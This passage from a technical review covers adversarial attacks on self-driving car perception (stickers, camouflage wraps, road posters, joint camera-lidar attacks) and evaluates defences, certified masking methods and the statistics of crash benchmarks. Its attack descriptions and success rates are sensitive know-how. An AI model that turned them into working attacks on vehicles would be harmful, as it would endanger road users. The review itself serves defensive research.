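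For stop signs, how well a detector resisted new attacks depended heavily on the attack used in training. The detector trained on RP2 stickers scored 40.78 percent mAP50 against FGSM, well below the undefended detector's 72.65 percent. Training on FGSM carried over much better, with scores of 87.83 percent against RP2 and 95.13 percent against Auto-PGD.

Smaller differences in the sign scores are hard to interpret because the test sets may not match. The mixed detector was tested on a random quarter of the images from each attack, or 104 images, and it is unclear from the paper whether the undefended detector was tested on the same ones. With so few images, a score around 85 percent has a margin of error of about seven points. Mixed training seems to have lowered the score against RP2 from 88.97 to 81.95 percent. Chance could explain that drop, but hardly one of 32 points. The random split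 also causes a problem in the distance test, where nearly identical neighbouring video frames can end up in both the training set and the test set.

The image-cleaning methods alter the model's input, not the model itself. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks but keeps edges. It raised the sign score under random noise from 70.49 to 94.64 percent but did little against Auto-PGD at close range. Random resizing and padding cut the close-range error under Auto-PGD to about 5 metres but made distant cars appear more than 20 metres closer than they were. Each of these methods takes about 20 milliseconds, which is two fifths of the time between images at 20 images a second.

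The diffusion model, an image generator that redraws the picture without the suspected alteration, gave the best sign scores by a clear margin. But it takes one to two seconds per image, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 to 27 metres in that time. Chen and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered copies of an image similarly. It brought only modest gains, scoring 76 to 80 percent against FGSM. They favour adversarial training largely because a retrained model runs as fast as the original.

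### Recovery from a known camouflage

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a paint pattern that hides a car from models that merge six camera images into one view from above. They designed it against one such model, BEVFormer-base. On a real Audi, it also hid the car from three other models in 42 to 64 percent of the cases in which they had detected the same car in normal paint.

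The researchers then fine-tuned eight models on 500 simulated examples of the camouflaged car and tested them on other simulated examples with different camera set-ups. The first five models in the table detect vehicles, and their score is average precision. The last three mark the area that vehicles occupy, and their score is the overlap with the true area. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

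| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after fine-tuning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 | 84% |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 | 88% |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 | 141% |
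| CVT | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 | 86% |
| SinBEVT | 0.570 | 0.273 | 0.549 | 93% |

After fine-tuning, Lift-Splat-Shoot scored higher on the camouflaged car than it had on the normal one before. Either the extra training on simulated images helped in general, or the model learned that this particular pattern means "car". The other models' results may be ambiguous in the same way. Testing the fine-tuned models on normally painted cars would help to separate the two explanations, but Lyu and colleagues report no such test.

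More importantly, the training and test images showed the same camouflage. Let $\theta_0$ be the original parameters, $\theta_1$ the parameters after fine-tuning, and $\delta_0$ the camouflage computed against $\theta_0$. Then

$$\ell(f_{\theta_1}(x+\delta_0),\,y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f_{\theta_1}(x+\delta),\,y)$$

The study tested the old camouflage against the fine-tuned model. An attacker would instead design a new camouflage against that model, and its effect can be far larger. Computing the first camouflage took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, so a second attempt would take little computing for anyone with access to the model. Fine-tuning is still useful as a repair. If police found a car with such a wrap, a fleet operator could collect or simulate images of it and update every vehicle.

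### Posters that vary

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Wang, He and colleagues tested what happens when the attack pattern changes. They used posters that lie flat on the road and make a detector report a vehicle where there is none. Their detectors, like those of Lyu and colleagues, build a view from above. An earlier poster with one fixed design succeeded in 91 percent of digital trials against a detector called BEVDet and 82.6 percent against BEVFormer. After the researchers added that poster to the training data and trained the detectors for two more passes, its success rate fell below 2 percent.

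They then used a generator that produces many different posters, all resembling ordinary road surface. These succeeded in 62.6 percent of trials against BEVDet and 44.5 percent against BEVFormer, and in about 20 percent after the same kind of retraining. Varied patterns therefore get round this defence better than a fixed one does, but they do not defeat it, since retraining removed more than half of their success.

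Varying the posters also makes the attack less effective. The preprint *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) reports that when the posters did not have to look like road surface, the generator's success rate against BEVDet rose from 62.6 to 80.3 percent, but the posters all came out much alike. Retraining would presumably counter those as easily as it countered the fixed poster. A defence that pushes attackers from one strong pattern towards many weaker ones is of some use, even if it does not stop them.

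A 20 percent success rate on single images also doesn't mean that one car in five would brake. The researchers placed the posters 7 to 10 metres ahead and counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1, a low threshold. At 30 miles per hour and 20 images a second, a car takes four or five images while crossing that three-metre stretch. Apollo's tracker needs four detections in a row, so the false vehicle would have to appear in almost every image. A car moving slowly through a junction would take many more images of the same poster and would be easier to fool.

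### Attacks that were not in the training set

Someone who designs an adaptive attack knows the defence and includes it in the search. One older defence, for example, smooths any part of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because many patches look like that. An attacker who knows this can compute a smoother patch. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass many of them. (Certified defences, which come with a proof, are an exception within their stated limits.)

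The main theoretical argument for adversarial training is that the model has no separate filter to evade, so an attacker has to search for a weakness in the new parameters, which were trained to resist that search. The best evidence for this argument comes from *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which trained general-purpose detectors on everyday photographs to which an algorithm had added both small patches on objects and changes of up to 4/255 across the whole image. Within each patch, the algorithm altered only the half to which the detector was most sensitive.

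They then attacked the trained detectors with full knowledge of the detectors' parameters. One attack used a patch on a person's body. The other two, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, covered whole outfits with a kind of pattern not used in training. The table shows how accurately Faster R-CNN detected people, measured like mAP50 but for people alone.

| Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
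| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Small changes everywhere only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Both, with whole patches | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Both, with patches limited to sensitive areas | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Adversarial training raised the detector's accuracy against AdvTexture from almost nothing to 60 percent, although the detector had never trained on patterned clothes and the attackers had full access to the model. Li and colleagues also tested ten defences without adversarial training, and none scored above 6 percent against either outfit. These attacks used computer-generated images, but the detector also found people wearing such clothes in most frames of four real videos.

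The results depend heavily on the details of the training method. Training on patches alone gave almost no protection, even against patches. In a separate comparison, doubling the width of the training patches cut accuracy against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6 percent, possibly because a large patch hides so much of the person that the detector has little left to learn from. The full method also carried over unevenly to other detectors. DN-DETR, a newer design, reached 56.8 percent against AdvCaT but only 16.8 percent against AdvTexture.

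Attacks on a commercial car would more often be built using another model, because the car's own software is secret. The method did very well against such attacks. Two kinds of patch computed against an ordinary Faster R-CNN reduced that model's accuracy to 31.7 and 54.4 percent, while the adversarially trained version scored 90.9 and 86.3 percent against the same patches. That may be enough against attacks that hide objects, because a car that remembers signs needs only one correct detection and a tracker needs only a few. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks that create false objects, which none of these clothing tests measured.

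There is also some evidence that training on a wide range of attacks helps. Zheng and colleagues assembled 94 types of patch, used them to retrain three defences that locate patches in an image, and tested the defences on two designs missing from the training set. Accuracy improved in all six combinations of defence and design, but from 4 to 71 percent in one and only from 18 to 22 percent in another. An adaptive attack had easily bypassed the original version of SAC, the defence with the largest gain. A defence that resists unfamiliar patches may therefore still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

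*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software that detects faked images. Training on several attacks improved resistance to unseen ones, but the benefit depended heavily on how closely the training data matched the test data. Detecting faked images is quite different from driving, but the result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a detector trained on stickers did badly against FGSM.

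### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on ordinary images. A detector might recognise a stop sign partly from faint textures that are usually useful but easy for an attacker to change. Adversarial training discourages the model from relying on these textures, which leaves it with fewer cues when the sign is small, dirty or badly lit.

The loss of accuracy on unattacked images varies widely. In Wu and colleagues' face recognition test, the version most resistant to the patterned spectacles lost about 20 percentage points on unaltered faces. Li and colleagues' detector lost only 0.8 points on ordinary photographs of pedestrians, from 96.2 to 95.4 percent, and improved on a second set of unattacked images. They kept the loss small partly by leaving half of the objects without a patch during training. They also started from a network that had already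 been through adversarial training on a large image collection. They did not test the YOLO family of detectors because no such network was available for it.

Even a small loss matters if attacks are rare. Suppose that adversarial training improves accuracy by $a$ points on attacked pedestrians and reduces it by $b$ points on all others. If a fraction $q$ of pedestrians carry an attack, average accuracy improves only when

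$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With Li and colleagues' figures for the patch, $a$ is 40.3 and $b$ is 0.8, so the break-even point is about 2 percent. If a smaller share of pedestrians than that wore an adversarial patch, the training would lower average accuracy, and nobody has suggested that the true share is close to 2 percent.

A developer may still reasonably accept some loss in ordinary performance, because an attacker can choose the place and time at which a missed pedestrian does the most harm. The 0.8-point loss may also shrink or vanish with better training, as the second set of images suggests. But anyone who wants to require adversarial training before cars are allowed on the road would have to show that it does not cause more deaths in ordinary traffic than it prevents in attacks. To show this, developers would need to measure both effects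 on driving data, at the distances where a car has to brake.

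## Defences that do not depend on training alone

Adversarial training can make a model harder to fool, but it almost never provides a proof that no sticker will fool it. A certified defence comes with such a proof, within stated limits. Other defences leave the model unchanged and check its output against a second sensor, the previous image or the map. Some only raise an alarm, so that the car can slow down or stop.

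### Double masking

A covered patch has no effect on a model, but the defender does not know where the patch is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) therefore uses a set of masks, blank rectangles placed so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. The method works with any classifier, a model that names what is in a picture without locating it.

If a picture of a stop sign is divided into 6 by 6 squares and an attacker can alter any block of 2 by 2, nine masks of 3 by 3 squares are enough to cover every block the attacker could choose. Each mask spans rows 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6, and columns 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6. Any two neighbouring rows lie within one of those ranges, and so do any two neighbouring columns, so each of the 25 possible blocks lies completely under at least one mask.

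A patch on rows 3–4 and columns 5–6 makes the classifier output "speed limit". Only the mask over rows 3–5 and columns 4–6 covers all of it. In the first round, the software classifies nine copies of the picture, each with a different mask. Eight come out as "speed limit" and one as "stop". If all nine results had matched, the software would have accepted that result. Because they differ, it keeps the mask on the copy with the minority result and adds each of the nine masks in turn as a second one. The patch stays covered throughout, so all nine results are "stop", and the software outputs "stop".

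A better-designed patch might also make the software read one of the other copies as "yield". But in that copy's second round, one of the added masks covers the patch and the result is "stop". The answers disagree, so the software discards "yield". If the second round rules out every minority answer, the software uses the majority answer.

The proof needs one condition. The classifier $f$ must give the correct label $y$ for the clean picture $x$ under every pair of masks from the set $\mathcal{M}$:

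$$f(x \odot m_1 \odot m_2) = y \quad \text{for all } m_1, m_2 \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $x \odot m$ is the picture with the area under mask $m$ blanked out. If the condition holds, a wrong label cannot win the first round unanimously, because one mask covers the patch and the classifier then returns $y$. A wrong label cannot win a second round either, because one of the second masks covers the patch. It also cannot win as the majority, because the copy whose first mask covers the patch would already have passed its second round with $y$. This argument does not depend on what the patch looks like, so it also holds against an attacker who knows the defence. For the small grid, checking the condition requires classifying the clean picture under 45 different maskings.

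The condition is demanding for the small picture, since two masks can hide half of it, but it is easier to meet at higher resolution. By the method's formula, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of 32 by 32, which covers about 2 percent of the picture. Xiang and his co-authors tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their best classifier was right on 83.9 percent of clean pictures, compared with 84.8 percent without the defence. It was provably right on 62.1 percent of pictures for any patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The other pictures may or may not be vulnerable. The provably right share was 46.1 percent for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5 percent for patches of 112 by 112.

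These patches are small for a road sign. On a 30-inch stop sign that just fills the picture, a patch covering 2 percent of the picture is a square a little over 4 inches wide, whereas the patches in the REAP benchmark were at least 10 inches wide. The developer must choose the maximum patch size in advance, and the proof does not cover larger ones. Two small patches are also harder to defend against than one patch of the same total area. In a test on 500 pictures, the certified rate was 63.2 percent for one 2 percent patch and 45.8 percent for two 1 percent patches.

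With 36 masks, the defence took 672 milliseconds per picture, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 9 metres in that time. The fastest setting took 79 milliseconds, but its certified rate was only 44.3 percent. Running the masked copies in parallel on several processors would reduce the processing time.

### Newer certificates, and the step to object detection

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace the two rounds with one and report a certified rate of 75.5 percent for the 2 percent patch on ImageNet. They place the masks so that each possible patch is covered by exactly six. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the software outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the majority label.

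This rule appears to have a flaw. Suppose the software reads "stop" in the six copies where the patch is covered, and the attacker lets it read "stop" in a seventh. The correct label now appears seven times, so the software falls back on the majority label, which the attacker may control. The paper proves that the masks cover every patch but not that the vote is safe, so the 75.5 percent should not count as a certified rate without a further proof. The single round may not save time either. The paper gives no running times, but by its formula this setting needs 1,176 masked copies of every picture, while PatchCleanser needs 36 when they all produce the same label and 1,296 at worst.

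Researchers also measure certified rates on test sets for which they have the clean pictures. A car has only the picture its camera has just taken, which may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the earlier masking defences cannot issue a certificate for a picture that has already fooled the classifier, even when they recover the right label. MRCert can issue one by testing up to four masks at once. It gave the right label with a certificate for 35.1 percent of the attacked ImageNet pictures that had fooled the classifier when the patch was 16 pixels wide, and for 24.8 percent when it was 32 pixels wide. The proof assumes no more than one patch per picture. Certifying the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

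A car needs a detector that finds every object in a street, not just one that names a single object. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, but those labels don't give the pedestrian's location. Masks also work poorly in street scenes, because a mask meant to remove an adversarial patch from a distant sign may be larger than the sign itself.

ObjectSeeker, by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), defends detectors against adversarial patches that hide objects. It draws many lines across and down the image, blanks out one side of each line in turn, and pools the detections. If the patch is on the blank side and the pedestrian on the other, the detector can find the pedestrian. The method does not need to know the patch's size or shape, and for certain objects it can prove that no patch within set limits will hide them. The proof does not cover patches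 that make the detector report false objects, and pooling would tend to keep those false detections.

Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against an existing patch attack, with one patch per image. It raised the accuracy with which Faster R-CNN detected people from 43.7 to 71.5 percent. NutNet, an uncertified defence, reached 86.1 percent. The certified defence was therefore about 15 points less accurate against this attack, though an attacker who has studied NutNet can design a stronger attack. PAD, another uncertified defence, held up well against such adaptive attacks but took about 30 seconds per image. ObjectSeeker's certificate assumes a single patch, and *DisPatch* (2025) found that ObjectSeeker performed significantly worse on images with several. The computation it needs also rises steeply if it has to allow for more patches.

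Formal verification uses a network's equations to calculate how far its output can move for any permitted change to the input. The detection task in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a cut-down version of YOLOv2 and images of 52 by 52 pixels. It requires proof that at least one box still identifies the object after small changes to the pixels. An ordinary detector input of 416 by 416 pixels has 64 times as many pixels. According to *LipSSD* (2026), verification is not yet applicable to large detectors.

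### Fooling camera and lidar together

Sensor fusion looks like a natural defence because a sticker that fools a camera means nothing to a lidar. How much protection it gives depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose that it lists an object if either sensor detects it. Let $p_c$ and $p_l$ be the chances that an attack hides a real object from the camera and the lidar, and $q_c$ and $q_l$ the chances that it creates a false one. If the sensors fail independently,

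$$P_{\text{hide}} = p_c\,p_l \qquad\qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1-(1-q_c)(1-q_l)$$

Suppose an attack has a 20 percent chance of fooling the camera and a 10 percent chance of fooling the lidar. If the car reacts to any object that either sensor detects, an attack that hides an object succeeds 2 percent of the time, and one that creates a false object succeeds 28 percent of the time. If the car requires both sensors to agree, these rates are reversed. Fusion can therefore protect against one kind of attack while making the car more vulnerable to the other, even if the sensors fail independently, as these figures assume.

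The assumption that the sensors fail independently is the weaker part of the argument. The same object may fool both sensors, which can raise the chance of hiding it from 2 percent to as much as 10 percent.

Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this in the CARLA simulator. They put a patch on the back of a vehicle to fool the camera and a specially shaped object on its roof to disturb the lidar. The roof object came from MSF-ADV, a 2021 method for designing 3D-printed objects that neither sensor detects. They compared BEVDet, a camera-only detector, with DAL, a related detector that also uses lidar. The table gives mean average precision, where a perfect score is 1.

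| Detector | Sensors attacked | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (camera only) | None | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BEVDet (camera only) | Camera | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DAL (camera and lidar) | Camera | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DAL (camera and lidar) | Camera and lidar | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Lidar apparently preserved most of the detector's performance when only the camera was attacked, but none of it when both were. The comparison is rough, because the study gives no score for DAL without an attack, and a score of 0.22 on untouched images is already poor. In a simple driving test, a car using the attacked perception system did not detect the vehicle ahead, accelerated and hit it.

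The attack in this experiment was white-box, so the attacker needed to know the detector's internals. The attacker also needed access to the vehicle being hidden, but not to the car being fooled. Xie and colleagues inserted the patch and the roof object into the simulated sensor data rather than building them. They showed that camera images altered to fool one detector could also fool another, cutting BEVFormer's score for cars from 0.24 to 0.07, but they did not test this with the joint attack. Their simulated car also carried radar, which the attacked model did not use.

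Fusion therefore makes it much harder, but not impossible, to hide a vehicle. Fusion helps less when only one sensor can provide the information. Lidar cannot read the word on a stop sign, and camera images may not reveal that lidar points along the camera's line of sight are false, as in the attack that Pajic worked on.

### Alarms at 20 images a second

A separate program can check camera images for signs of tampering. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a small one for cars with three cameras whose views overlap. It condenses each image into 64 numbers. One part of its network then compares the three views, which should agree where they overlap, and another compares the current images with the previous ones, which should differ only slightly. The program classifies the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: sound that shakes the camera's stabiliser and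 blurs the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, or small pixel changes that produce ghost objects.

On 4,450 test samples from CARLA, AD² detected all 2,670 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 1,780 normal samples. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics card, which is negligible when images arrive every 50 milliseconds. But the test was easy in some respects. The training and test samples came from different routes in the same simulator and contained the same three attacks, and the attackers knew nothing of the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that an attack designed to evade the detector would need implausibly precise sound or interference. That may be right for those attacks, but AD² was not built to recognise a printed patch, such as a sticker on a sign, which is a real object and looks the same to every camera and from one image to the next.

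Even a perfect score on 1,780 normal samples leaves room for trouble on the road. If a detector raises a false alarm on a fraction $r$ of images and checks $f$ images a second, the number of false alarms per hour is

$$N = 3600\,f\,r$$

Even with no false alarms in 1,780 independent samples, the true rate could be as high as 0.17 percent at 95 percent confidence. CyberDet, an older detector in the same test, classified 98.1 percent of all samples correctly and raised false alarms on 2.5 percent of the normal ones.

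| False-alarm rate per image | False alarms per hour at 10 images a second | At 20 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (CyberDet) | 900 | 1,800 |
| 0.17% (upper limit for AD²) | About 60 | About 120 |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Real attacks are presumably very rare, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate could raise far more false alarms than real ones. If one attack occurred in every 10,000 hours of driving, a detector that checked 10 images a second and wrongly flagged 0.001 percent of harmless images would raise about 3,600 false alarms for each attack.

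An obvious remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. At a rate of 0.1 percent per image, three independent false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours at 10 images a second. But false alarms are not independent. Low sun can last for a minute and set off hundreds in succession. Waiting also lets through attacks that come and go. When Sahu and colleagues blurred only every eleventh image, roughly two a second, the driving score of Transfuser, one of their two simulated driving systems, fell from 100 to 36. A rule that waits for three alarms in a row would ignore that attack completely. (They used a single 1.1-kilometre route, and some of their other scores rose and fell erratically, so the size of the drop means little.)

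Other detectors look for anything unfamiliar rather than learning particular attacks. A common method learns the main ways in which ordinary images vary, measures how much of a new image those variations fail to capture, and raises an alarm if too much is left over. In principle this covers snow and dust as well as attacks, which none of the certified defences do. In the AD² tests, one such method recognised every blurred image but labelled all the ghost-object images, and 99 percent of the normal ones, as electromagnetic interference. That was only one method on one task, but even a threshold that 99 percent of ordinary images pass would produce 360 false alarms an hour at 10 images a second. An unfamiliar image is also not necessarily dangerous, since an object detector may still recognise a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

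Some attack detectors also come with proofs. The method in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) is proven to reject every attack that keeps its pixel changes below a small limit, but it also rejects some clean images. The proof does not cover patches.

### Checks against the map and against physics

A car that stops at every stop sign on its map, even when its camera does not detect the sign, loses only a few seconds if the sign has been removed. If the camera detects a sign that is not on the map, the sign may be fake or temporary, so the car can look for supporting evidence, such as cones, a junction or other drivers stopping. Maps do not list pedestrians or parked vans, so checking against a map cannot catch errors in detecting them, which are the most serious.

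Software can check perception results against physical laws, which apply to every object. A sign should look 1.5 times as wide at 20 metres as it did at 30. A solid object blocks laser pulses, so a cluster of lidar points with clearly measured road behind it is suspect. If a stereo camera puts an obstacle 10 metres away in one image and 30 metres away in the next, 50 milliseconds later, the obstacle would have to be moving at an implausible 400 metres per second relative to the car. Software can reject the second reading and keep the first for a moment.

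An attacker who knows the limit can stay below it. An error that grows by half a metre per image looks like a vehicle moving at an ordinary 10 metres per second, and it reaches 20 metres in two seconds. The vehicle camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* produced a gradual shift of this kind. A pattern that misleads the camera from the start may never cause a jump.

### Slowing down, stopping and being made to stop

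A check is useful only if the car can do something sensible when the check detects a problem. A driver-assistance system can hand over to the driver if the driver is paying attention. A Level 4 car has to slow down, pull over, stop where it is or ask a remote operator for help. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller with prepared manoeuvres such as safe parking, but leave it to future work.

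Slowing down is often the best first response. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car that needs 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour needs less than 4 metres from 15 miles per hour. At half the speed, the car also collects twice as many images per metre, which gives the detector more chances to find a pedestrian. But stopping completely can be dangerous, because a car that halts on a freeway or across a junction may cause a collision.

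Too much caution also stops a car from being useful. Interfuser, the other driving system in the AD² study, has a safety controller that limits what the car may do. Even with no attack, Interfuser drove so slowly and stopped unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time after 74 percent of the route. The controller probably helped under some attacks, though. With ghost objects in every image at the weaker setting, Interfuser scored 70 and Transfuser scored 23.

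Fallback also gives an attacker an easier target. Making a car misread a sign in a particular way takes skill, but lowering its confidence in what it perceives may take only a strange pattern or a bright light. Xiang and his co-authors raised this problem in the PatchCleanser paper. In their tests, an older masking defence called Minority Reports, which only detects attacks, had a certified rate of up to 74.3 percent, well above PatchCleanser's. But an attacker can make it raise an alarm on every image, which would leave a driverless car with no answer to act on.

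A pattern that stops one car can stop a whole fleet, because the cars run the same software. If 30 driverless taxis an hour pass a pattern that stops them all, and a remote operator needs 20 minutes to release each one, about ten will be stopped there at any time. On a narrow street, one stopped car is enough to block traffic. The San Francisco activists used cones to stop driverless cars in a similar way.

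Operators can limit the damage from an attack. After the first alarm, a car can slow down and continue on its other sensors if they show a clear road, and the operator can route the rest of the fleet around the spot. Someone could still exploit this response to close a street to driverless taxis, but that is much better than a crash. How strongly a car should react depends on how often its alarms are real. With 3,600 false alarms for each attack, stopping at every alarm makes sense only if stopping for a real attack prevents more than 3,600 times the harm that a needless stop causes. Easing off the accelerator does much less harm when the alarm is false, so it can be worthwhile even if it prevents much less.

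### Guarantees, costs and gaps

Only the masking defences in this table guarantee anything, and their guarantees are narrow.

| Defence | Guarantee | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double masking | No single patch up to a stated size can change the label of a certified picture | 79 to 672 milliseconds per picture | Larger patches, locating objects, light or interference across the whole image |
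| ObjectSeeker | No single patch can hide a certified object | Many detector runs per image | False objects, several patches |
| Camera–lidar fusion | None | Extra sensors | Objects designed to fool both, lettering on signs |
| AD² | None | 0.16 milliseconds per check, plus any false alarms | Printed patches, new kinds of attack, adaptive attackers |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | None | Frequent false alarms | Attacks that resemble ordinary images |
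| Map checks | None | Keeping the map current | People, vehicles, temporary signs |
| Motion checks | None | Little computing time | Slow drift, errors present from the start |
| Slowing or stopping | None | Delays, rear-end collisions, blocked streets | Errors that raise no alarm, deliberate false alarms |

Combining several of these defences reduces missed attacks only to the extent that they miss different ones, and it also increases false alarms. Five monitors that each raise 0.36 false alarms an hour could interrupt a taxi every 33 minutes if the car stopped for any of them. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer defences that correct the list of objects without interrupting the drive, as fusion and masking try to do, and to have the car at most slow down for most alarms.

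## What "safe enough" means and what the crash record shows

No known defence removes every perception error, so whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads depends on the standard it has to meet. "Safe enough" can refer to any of four tests, and a car can pass one while failing another.

### Four tests and one awkward fleet

A fleet passes the overall test if it causes fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers would over the same miles. It passes the careful-driver test if it drives at least as well as a competent, sober and attentive human. Britain has written a version of this test into law. A fleet passes the group test if no group of road users, such as cyclists, is worse off than it would be with human drivers.

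The remaining test is the absence of unreasonable risk. The developer lists the ways the car could cause harm, sets a limit for each, and must show that the car stays within those limits. Waymo makes the absence of unreasonable risk the main goal of its safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Suppose that human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, and that driverless cars covering the same miles would kill 50.

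| Deaths in a year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 15 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Twelve of the 15 cyclists die because the cars do not recognise bicycles with a large cargo box on the front and drive into them at full speed in daylight, which an attentive human driver would almost never do.

The fleet passes the overall test easily but fails the group test, because five more cyclists die each year. If $a_g$ is the number of deaths in group $g$ with driverless cars and $h_g$ the number with human drivers, the two tests are

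$$\text{overall: } \sum_g a_g < \sum_g h_g \qquad\qquad \text{group: } a_g \le h_g \ \text{ for every } g$$

The result of the group test depends on how finely it divides people. If the table had only two rows, for people inside and outside vehicles, the fleet would pass, with 30 deaths outside vehicles instead of 40. If the victims of each new kind of failure, such as riders of cargo bikes, counted as a separate group, hardly any car would pass. Regulators would have to choose the groups before seeing the results.

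One can apply the careful-driver test to total deaths or to each situation separately. If sober, attentive drivers would kill only 40 people over the same miles, the fleet fails on the total, and it fails on cargo bikes regardless. An adversarial patch on a stop sign causes the same sort of failure, because any human driver can still read the sign. Someone who applies the test to each situation therefore has good reason to demand robustness to attack, while someone who cares only about the total has reason to do so only if attacks are common enough to change it.

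Whether the risk to cyclists is unreasonable depends on what the developer knew and could have done. If the developer could fix the problem with a few thousand pictures of cargo bikes, or keep the cars off streets where people ride them, few would call twelve deaths a year reasonable. If no sensible amount of testing would have revealed the problem, the risk might count as reasonable at release but not after the first death.

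### Waymo's 271 million miles

In September 2026, Waymo published the crash record of its driverless cars through the end of June. It covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and includes crashes regardless of fault. The counts in the first three rows below follow from Waymo's percentages and differences.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
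|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are few enough for luck to matter. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same mileage. The true reduction would then be between 85 and 99 percent, which is still large.

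Outsiders can check the number of Waymo's crashes, because operators have to report them to NHTSA. The number to expect of human drivers takes more work. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then weights each area by how much its own cars drive there:

$$B = \sum_i w_i\, b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the human crash rate in area $i$, $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, and $B$ is the benchmark. If people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and Waymo drives 80 percent of its miles downtown, the benchmark is 5.2 crashes per million miles, compared with 4 if Waymo split its miles evenly.

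Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo uses a government estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it multiplies the human injury crash rate by $1/0.68$, or 1.47. It does not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator reports a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so comparing the fleet's rate with the crash rate would make an average fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

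These choices affect the percentages more than the direction of the result. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco's streets may be that much more dangerous, or its police may record injuries differently. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the overall injury benchmark were 5.6 times too high.

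Waymo's comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The cities it covers get no appreciable snow. It also excludes freeways, so it omits the closed lanes and ramps that led to recalls this year. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

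### A check by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's total includes the same miles, so the IIHS comparison is a separate analysis but does not add a new sample.

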